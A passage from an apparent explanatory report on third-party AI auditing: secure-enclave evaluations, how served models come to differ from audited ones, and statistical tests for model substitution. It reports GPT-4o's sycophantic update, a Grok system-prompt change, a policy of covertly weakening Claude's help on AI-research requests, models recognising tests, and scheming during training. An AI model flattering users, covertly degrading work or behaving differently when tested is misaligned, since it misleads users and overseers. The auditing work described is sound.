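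In the fifth step, each side must approve code that it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, and a program checks that the hidden code uses no others. AVERI could then approve Google's code without learning how Gemini works, knowing that the hidden parts couldn't send AVERI's questions out.

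The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depended on proprietary components that would have taken a great deal of engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system, because its builds require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

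These gaps matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave should protect customers from the cloud provider, which here was also the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to subvert its own security system to see them. That is still much better protection than an ordinary programming interface, where Google receives the prompts in plain text. An enclave on another company's cloud, with someone else verifying the attestation, would have left AVERI less dependent on Google.

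The public learned nothing about how safe the model is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's pilot report, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free access to their models, including Google DeepMind's.

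The evaluation was also entirely black-box. Trask and colleagues describe AVERI working with prompts and outputs, but not activations, gradients or fine-tuning. This access let AVERI see how the model responded to dangerous requests, but not search for hidden abilities.

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training a model on those exact questions, but not on similar ones. Secrecy also doesn't stop the model from recognising a test, since a request for help with a chemical weapon may look like a test even if nobody at Google has read it. The clearest benefit is that the evaluators can reuse the questions.

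Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was an easy model to start with. It ran on a single chip, and Google had made it generally available in July 2025, describing it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. But the test involved real secrets on both sides, unlike OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of public biology data in place of confidential questions.

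Coordination between people took up most of the time in that trial. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The Gemini team likewise found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. The team put the enclave's slowdown at less than 5%, but took that figure from NVIDIA rather than measuring it in the pilot.

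### Examining internals inside an enclave

An auditor can run interpretability tools as well as prompts inside an enclave. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight connected chips. It used a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used.

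The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% with the tool running, compared with 7% in ordinary use. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions from the processor to the graphics chip. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction, but the tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the software has to send every instruction separately. The enclave encrypts this traffic, so the slowdown grows with the number of messages.

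Those percentages don't include the time the tool itself adds. In another test, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. Together, the tool and enclave made the task take almost five times as long, mostly because of the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the replay only for the layers the auditor wants to examine. Even without that improvement, an auditor who needs a few thousand transcripts could probably tolerate the delay.

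A harder problem is deciding what the auditor may take out. Activations can reveal weights. Take a unit that multiplies two inputs by two secret weights, a and b, and adds the results. If an auditor sees that inputs of 2 and 3 give 4, while inputs of 1 and 1 give 1.5, she has two equations:

2a + 3b = 4

a + b = 1.5

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 1. If every unit in a layer has 10,000 inputs, she needs 10,000 sufficiently different examples. Each token of text provides one, so the activations from about 7,500 words could in principle reveal the whole layer. She would need to record the layer's inputs as well as its outputs, and rounding would make the calculation harder. Even so, keeping the weights inside the enclave doesn't make it safe for a developer to release unlimited activations.

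The developer could allow recordings from only a few layers, limit how much data leaves the enclave, or release results instead of activations. For example, a deception probe can run inside the enclave and return one score per answer. This reveals far less about the model, but the auditor can't search the activations for things she didn't plan to measure.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface with controls of this kind. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

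Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini test used one chip and the GLM-5.1 test used eight, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need enclaves spread over many machines. According to the 2024 trial's report, larger clusters could leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

### Other ways to keep the weights with the developer

Besides using an enclave, auditors can work in the developer's offices, query the model's internals remotely, or send their code to the developer to run. *TRUCE* (2024) also describes a trusted third party that holds both the model and the test questions.

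| Arrangement | Can the developer read the tests? | Possible access to internals | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Usually | Whatever the developer permits | That the machines run the model the developer names, and that staff have withheld nothing important |
| Remote interface for activations | Yes | Selected activations, perhaps steering | That the numbers come from the named model and nobody has altered them |
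| Code the developer runs | Yes | Potentially everything, since the code runs alongside the weights | That the developer ran the code unchanged on the right model and reported every result |
| Neutral host | No | Potentially everything | That the host is honest and secure, and received the right weights |
| Secure enclave | Not if the protection holds | Outputs in the Gemini test, activations in the GLM-5.1 test | The chip manufacturer, the attestation service and any code nobody could inspect |

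None of these arrangements proves that the model being tested is the one customers use. Proving this requires further evidence, such as a fingerprint of the weight file or a cryptographic proof.

Working on the developer's premises is the only option that routinely lets auditors question staff and follow up on what they hear. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and supervision makes them harder to copy. But the developer can record whatever auditors type into its computers. This matters a lot if the auditor wants to reuse a test, though it may hardly matter when investigating a past incident.

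Researchers can already study the internals of open models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service in the United States, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers send code that reads or changes the models' activations, which saves them the cost of the hardware. The service doesn't have to protect the weights, because anyone can download them. A researcher who doubts a result can run the same model elsewhere.

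An auditor of a closed model couldn't do that. She would have to trust that the activations she received were genuine, as Goyal and colleagues assumed in their tests with a cheating developer. The developer would also have to limit what she could record, for the same reason as in an enclave.

Sending code to the developer is the easiest arrangement to set up, and Apollo Research has proposed a version of it for checking models during training. MINT Research reports that under Apollo's proposal, the developer could run a fixed set of tests on intermediate checkpoints, or run the auditor's grading prompts itself. Evaluators could then look for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) that appears midway through training but is no longer visible in the final model. Apollo also wants the raw reasoning from these tests, which could expose trade secrets. It therefore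 suggests keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data leaves them.

If a fixed set of tests turns up an odd answer from one checkpoint, however, the auditor has to write a new test and ask the developer to run it. She also has little protection against a developer that runs the tests several times and reports only the best result. Running the tests in an enclave would let her confirm that her code was unchanged, but she would need a record of every run to know she had seen all the results.

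A neutral host would solve more of these problems, since it could give auditors deep access and hide their questions from the developer. But it would hold a complete copy of each model's weights, possibly from several rival companies, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves. Developers that won't give an auditor a copy are unlikely to give one to a host unless it can show that its own staff can't read the weights, which would probably require enclaves too.

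Enclaves might also allow checks on some of the confidential documents that outside auditors rarely see. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model inside an enclave to act as the auditor. The model could repeatedly check a company's internal practices, and the attestation would confirm which model and instructions were in use. It could search the internal Slack messages that OpenAI's evaluators could not read in November and release only the answers to questions both sides had agreed on. The company would still decide which messages to put into the enclave, so the outside auditor would have to trust that none were missing.

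## How can the model people use come to differ from the one that was audited?

A developer can change a model the day after an audit, even if the auditor tested exactly the model that customers were using. An audit examines one configuration at one time, but a name such as GPT-4o or Claude Fable 5 can cover many configurations. Several of the best-documented changes did not alter the parameters, so checking that the weight file was still the same would not have revealed them.

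In the public cases so far, companies have made mistakes, released updates without announcing them, or announced them where few people looked. A company's motive matters for assigning blame but doesn't affect whether the audit still describes the service.

### What can change

| What changes | Who can change it | Who would notice | Findings it can invalidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, through a new checkpoint or fine-tuning | The developer's training teams | Users, if tone or ability shifts noticeably | Potentially all, including anything learned from activations |
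| Numerical precision and the code that picks tokens | Engineers who run the servers, at the developer or a cloud company | Often nobody at first | Error rates and anything that depends on exact probabilities |
| Run-time settings, such as how long the model reasons | Product teams, and sometimes users | People doing difficult work | Scores on ability tests |
| System prompt | Staff with access to it, and businesses building on the model | Users, if replies become strange | Political slant, tone, refusals, quality of work |
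| Filters | The developer's safety teams | People with harmless requests that the filter blocks | Resistance to misuse, and how often the service refuses |
| Routing | The developer | Users, if the service labels its answers | Any average over all requests |
| Variants for particular customers | The developer | Anyone who can compare two variants | Anything measured on a different variant |

Numerical precision is probably the least familiar of these differences. Companies usually train a model with at least 16 bits for each parameter. They can then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits (quantisation) so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In the earlier example, one training step moved a unit's weights from 0.5 and 1 to 0.46 and 0.94. If the server stores weights only in steps of 0.25, it rounds them back to 0.5 and 1.

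In this contrived case, rounding undid the training. Rounding errors in a real model are mostly small and partly cancel out, but an auditor who tested the 16-bit version can't assume that every small adjustment from safety training survives in a 4-bit version.

### Mistakes

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users, and none of them involved new parameters. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on August 5, when some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming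 tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in reply to a question in English. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the third bug. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips calculate the token probabilities together. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

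Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fault drops the first token, the software chooses between the other two with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and can't choose the token that was most likely. Anthropic found that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and that the fault could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 12, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified the causes. It published a full explanation on September 17, six weeks after the first bug began. Anthropic added that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers have to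 trust that claim unless they can detect such changes from outside.

A second episode, in spring 2026, mixed errors with deliberate choices. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut long waits. It explained this in a message inside the product, and users could change the setting back, though most didn't.
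- On March 26 it released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

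Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. None of them affected the programming interface, where outside auditors usually test. An auditor could have correctly reported in early April that Claude was working as well as ever, while programmers rightly complained that it had become forgetful.

### Deliberate changes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users can favour agreeable answers.

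The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. An auditor who had measured in March how readily GPT-4o agreed with false or harmful statements would not have been told that her results were out of date.

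OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, but its safety documents can still lag behind the model. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) followed on October 27. OpenAI reported that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, so an audit of the launch version would have made ChatGPT look considerably worse than it had become. Outdated findings can also make a model look better than it is, and a developer has little reason to object when they do.

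The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 required no training. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the new instruction directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in reply to questions about topics such as business software. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

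xAI said that an individual, not the company, intended the change. Outsiders can't verify this because xAI named nobody and gave few technical details. People noticed quickly because the replies were so far off topic. An instruction to soften criticism of one politician, used only in replies about that politician, could have lasted much longer. It would have invalidated an audit of Grok's political balance just as thoroughly.

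Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed from the tested model on the day it was released. In April 2025 Meta entered a version in LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public release found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had won the votes.

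Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not indicate that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

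A buyer could have relied on the popularity ranking as if it were an audit. The label was accurate but left out what people needed to know. People found the difference easily because Llama's weights are public, so anyone could run the other version. With a closed model, outsiders might have had access to only one of the two versions.

### When a router sends some requests elsewhere

Suppose an auditor finds that a model fails on 1% of requests. The developer then adds a router that sends 5% of traffic to a variant that fails on 20%. The failure rate for the whole service becomes

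0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%

If a router sends 95% of requests to the audited model, which fails 1% of the time, and 5% to a variant that fails 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is 1.95%. This is almost twice the audited rate, and slightly more than half of all failures come from the variant. If the router picks requests at random, everyone faces the same 1.95% risk. If it picks them by topic or keeps certain users on the variant, the affected users face a 20% failure rate while everyone else faces 1%.

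Routing can also make a service safer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used filters to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. Its older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that users would always be told. It also sold the same parameters to a small group of vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. An audit of the parameters would apply to both products, but a test of how one responds to a request for hacking tools would be weak evidence of how the other responds.

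Anthropic treated a fourth category, requests for help with developing frontier language models, differently. According to a passage Willison quoted from the original system card, Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests, through methods such as altering the prompt, steering the activations or light fine-tuning. It would not switch models or inform the user. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but a user could not tell when it applied.

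Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even if every affected answer had been useless, a 1% failure rate across the service would have risen only to about 1.03%. An auditor measuring the average would be unlikely to notice that increase. But an engineer designing AI chips might have had much of a day's work affected. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse.

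Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible too (statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It also rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and logged the changes at the front.

OpenAI's routing falls between these two kinds of disclosure. In September 2025 it began testing a router that could send individual messages in a ChatGPT conversation to another model when the subject became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". A user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. The Decoder reports that some users did suspect one and identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

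In 2026 OpenAI also began sending some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated monitors detected possible hacking. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained the policy, only a test version of one program displayed a notice of the switch, and the other programs were due to add one within days. Legitimate users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI offers its newer GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

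### Why two honest audits can disagree

In the earlier example of the service with the 1.95% failure rate, an auditor who sends 1,000 requests before the developer adds the router should expect about 10 failures, and one who repeats the test afterwards should expect about 20. If they don't know about the router, each has some reason to think that the other was careless.

Two auditors can get different results even if they test on the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when a filter stops a Fable 5 request in one of the apps, Opus 4.8 answers it, but the programming interface by default returns only a refusal and the reason for it. Suppose both auditors send the same 100 questions about dangerous viruses, and the filter stops all of them. The auditor using the app gets up to 100 replies from Opus 4.8, some of which may contain useful information, while the auditor using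 the programming interface gets 100 refusals. Both could truthfully publish their results as a test of Claude Fable 5.

After a switch to the weaker model, the app keeps using it for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The filters also scan files, search results and stored memories, so the same question can trigger a switch for one auditor and not for another. Anthropic updated its biology filter on its own platforms on August 6, 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. It has also changed the substitute model for blocked biology questions from Opus 4.8, which answered them in June, to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked questions about hacking.

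The Claude bugs of 2025 affected some platforms far more than others. At the worst point, 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. An auditor using Google's cloud would almost certainly have missed the problem.

An auditor's own work can also change which model she gets. OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.3-Codex initially applied to whole accounts, and testing a model's hacking skills looks much like trying to hack. If the checks flagged her account, she could easily measure GPT-5.2 instead and publish the scores as GPT-5.3-Codex's. OpenAI showed the responding model in its request logs, so an auditor who checked them could catch the mistake.

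Some differences arise before release. Anthropic gives outside testers different versions of a model, some with training to avoid harm and some without. Many of its human-run tests of Mythos 5's biological abilities used an earlier version of the model. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. This approach is reasonable because such tests take time and training continues, but the findings apply to the released model only if Anthropic's expectation is right.

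Auditors can replicate a finding only if the old configuration still exists, and often it doesn't. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a new filter, built after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. If another auditor had found a bypass in those first three days and could not repeat it in July, she would not know whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw or she had made a mistake. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was better placed to tell, because it tested both the old and new safeguards.

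Even full access doesn't always let engineers confirm a fault. Anthropic suspected that the third bug of August 2025 had affected Sonnet 4, but its own engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model after extensive investigation. They reversed the change as a precaution.

### The case for changing a model without notice

Developers sometimes need to change a model within hours. When OpenAI saw that GPT-4o was flattering users, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. If a rule had required a week's notice, millions of people would have had the flattering model for another week. Anthropic likewise plans to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind, such as one being used to attack power grids or banks.

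Explaining a fix can also help attackers. From a detailed notice, they may learn how the bypass worked and, if the fix reaches some cloud platforms before others, where it still works. Visible safeguards have a similar weakness, because an attacker who sees each refusal can keep adjusting the request until one gets through. Anthropic used this argument to defend its hidden limits on Fable 5. It said that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, which takes time to get right, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The concern about probing appears to be genuine, since Anthropic now charges for some refused requests specifically to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters.

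Making safeguards robust also inconveniences ordinary users. The filter Anthropic added before Fable 5's return flags more harmless requests during routine programming, even though Anthropic had found that much weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report.

These are good reasons not to require advance notice or a full technical explanation, but much weaker reasons for keeping no public record. From an entry such as "cybersecurity filter changed, June 30", attackers would learn little that they couldn't discover by trying their old methods, while an auditor would learn which of her results to recheck. Anthropic's help page already gives the date of the biology filter's update and lists the platforms that don't have it yet. Auditors bound by confidentiality could receive the details that would be risky to publish.

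Keeping such a record would take staff time and invite complaints, and deciding what to include would be hard. A routine server adjustment made the first Claude bug much worse, and Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect the adjustment with the surge in complaints. A rule limited to significant changes would have left it out. Requiring developers to record every adjustment could produce more entries than anyone would read, and the record would still omit bugs they hadn't found.

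## Can users detect an undisclosed change from outside?

Customers can look for changes without relying on the developer's records by sending a model a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with a reference. This works well when somebody has replaced the whole model, but it is much less reliable when the change is slight or affects few requests. A customer who finds a difference usually can't tell what caused it.

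The reference for comparison is often the hardest part to get. It may be a copy of the weights, a service the customer trusts, or answers saved earlier. A customer who buys access to a closed model directly from its developer can use only saved answers.

Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to models they didn't develop. They offer endpoints, addresses where software can send requests to a named model. Many run the same open-weight models, while resellers pass requests on to closed models such as Claude, often at a discount. Both can save money by answering with a different model from the one they named to the customer, which is called model substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to run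 GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### False alarms, power and the number of queries

One strange answer proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Her starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that for every prompt x and answer y

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the reference model's probability of giving that answer and Q is the endpoint's. If the answers she collects would be very unlikely under this assumption, she rejects it and flags the endpoint. A false alarm is a flag on an honest endpoint. The test's power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that really does differ. She can make false alarms rarer by demanding stronger evidence, but the test then has less power unless she collects more answers.

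Suppose the true model, asked for a random number from 1 to 100, says "37" 10% of the time, and a cheaper substitute says it 60% of the time. A reseller uses the substitute for 10% of requests. The rate of 37s becomes

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

The auditor has to tell 15% from 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the number of queries she needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

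Here p₀ is the honest rate, p₁ is the rate with substitution, and the constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.15, she needs about 250 queries. If the reseller substitutes on only 1% of requests, the rate of 37s is 10.5% and she needs about 22,600. Substitution that is ten times rarer takes about ninety times as many queries to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates. The Claude routing bug of August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests, and few customers could afford enough queries to detect a change that rare.

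The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the honest rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from an equal number of reference answers, the 10% case takes about 540 queries to each endpoint.

An auditor gains more from a better marker than from more queries. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the substitute often gives an answer that the true model almost never gives, the number of queries needed rises in proportion to 1/share instead of 1/share², where share is the fraction of requests sent to the substitute. Suppose the substitute still answers "37" 60% of the time, but the true model does so less than once in 5,400 queries. The auditor can then flag the endpoint as soon as one 37 appears, and about 270 queries give an 80% chance of catching substitution on 1% of requests. Closely related models may have no such marker.

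### Comparing whole answers

An auditor seldom knows a good marker in advance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole answers instead. Their test goes roughly like this:

1. Send the same prompts to the reference model and the endpoint, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each.
2. Score how alike two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same character.
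3. Average this score over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of endpoint answers, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the averages for the reference pairs and the endpoint pairs, then subtract twice the average for the mixed pairs.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. Flag the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one.

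If both groups come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar on average as pairs within a group, and the result is close to zero. For example, suppose a prompt has one-letter answers, and the reference returns A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the endpoint returns each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and so do mixed pairs. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

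In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantised or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical trace in their text). It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code even when the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because full fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

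Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that would alter the output. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded, as the paper states. All of its endpoints passed. The results are too old to be good evidence about any of these companies now, but they showed that an ordinary customer could audit an open-weight model this way.

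### Slight and partial changes

A provider trying to save money without getting caught could quantise the advertised model, or substitute a different one on only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available detection methods against both tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

| Method | Result | Further weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy on quantised models, the same as guessing | Needs labelled text from each model |
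| Ask the model what it is | Usually names the family, but is right about size or precision less than 5% of the time | A system prompt can supply a false name |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Power below 20% for smaller quantised models | For larger models, power fell to chance when 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version |
| Compare benchmark scores | Nearly identical, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on a general knowledge test | A provider can recognise well-known questions |
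| Compare the answers when both models always pick the likeliest token | Never an exact match across 100 prompts, even with supposedly identical models | Makes honest providers look dishonest |
| Compare the probabilities behind the tokens | The strongest signal | Needs the weights, and many providers don't return probabilities |

The style classifiers failed because a quantised model writes almost exactly like the original. In earlier work, classifiers with the same set-up had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller members of one family with about 80%.

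The results for the maximum mean discrepancy are much worse than those Gao and colleagues reported, so its power evidently depends a lot on the model and the set-up. An auditor should try the test on a copy of the model that is known to be quantised before relying on a pass.

### Three tests from 2026

Researchers have since built tests specifically for resellers and partial substitution. Zhang and colleagues' IRIS prompts a model for coin flips, digits and other random strings, because language models are bad at producing random output and each is biased in its own way. Before querying the suspect endpoint, the auditor collects these strings from a trusted reference endpoint and from likely substitutes, trains a classifier on them, and calculates how many queries the test will need.

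Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating resellers by mixing real answers from 17 models. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time using 80 queries, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mainly because the two models were closely related or the claimed model had no distinctive patterns in its answers. When IRIS had samples from the substitute, it could also estimate the share of substituted requests to within about 4 percentage points.

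*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller with the official endpoint by using questions about obscure numerical facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. In between are questions that a model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number every time, but that other models often answer differently. KBF uses the official endpoint to generate such questions, keeps those the endpoint answers the same way under different settings, and stores the answers. It then measures how often the official endpoint's new answers differ from the stored ones, and flags a reseller whose answers differ from them significantly more often.

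For Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated queries to the official endpoint gave different answers on 1.3% of questions. One reseller's answers differed from the official endpoint's on 43.8% of questions and another's on 13.4%, and KBF flagged both. It did not flag a reseller at 5.4%, which was within the margin it allows for noise. In controlled trials, KBF caught all 155 complete replacements with a model that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without substitution. It caught partial substitution 95% of the time only when the share of substituted requests reached 15% to 34% for a budget model, or 22% to 55% for a model of the same class.

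*API-TAIL* takes another approach, which requires a copy of the claimed model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run that copy on each answer the endpoint returns and calculate how surprising the copy finds it. A token to which the copy gives a probability of 50% has a surprisal of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6. Each answer gets a score:

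z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest provider might use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. This shifts all the answers' scores together, so the method fits the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because a substitute tends to produce a few answers that stand out at any temperature.

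When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the claimed model's predecessor. When the predecessor's answers were long and came from its developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with more requests or a larger share of substituted answers.

| Test | What the auditor must already have | Queries to the suspect | Partial substitution it can find |
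|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, by Zhang and colleagues | A trusted endpoint for the claimed model | 80 in the main trial | 30% of requests, 85% of the time, if the models are distinct enough |
| KBF, by Fang and colleagues | The official endpoint | Roughly 100 to 700 questions, sent in batches | 15% to 55% of requests, 95% of the time |
| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | The weights and hardware to run them | 200 in the main trial | 10% of requests, at least 69% of the time in most settings |

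These figures come from different models and different kinds of cheating, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Fang and colleagues, however, ran several tests side by side on five models, with varied role instructions, temperatures and background documents. In 30 trials without cheating, KBF raised no false alarms, IRIS raised 6, and the maximum mean discrepancy test raised 29. KBF's inventors designed this comparison, and its conditions favor KBF.

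All three are black-box tests, but the auditor also needs a reference to compare against, and having one is itself a kind of privileged access. For an open model, she can use the published weights, though running a large model is expensive. For a closed model, she can check a reseller against the developer's official endpoint, provided the developer serves her country and the endpoint runs the model the developer says it does.

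Some methods need even more cooperation from the provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor gets access to a model before deployment and trains an add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words. The auditor can then check the published summaries without further access to the model. This could work only with a provider that agrees to be audited.

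### What counts as the same model?

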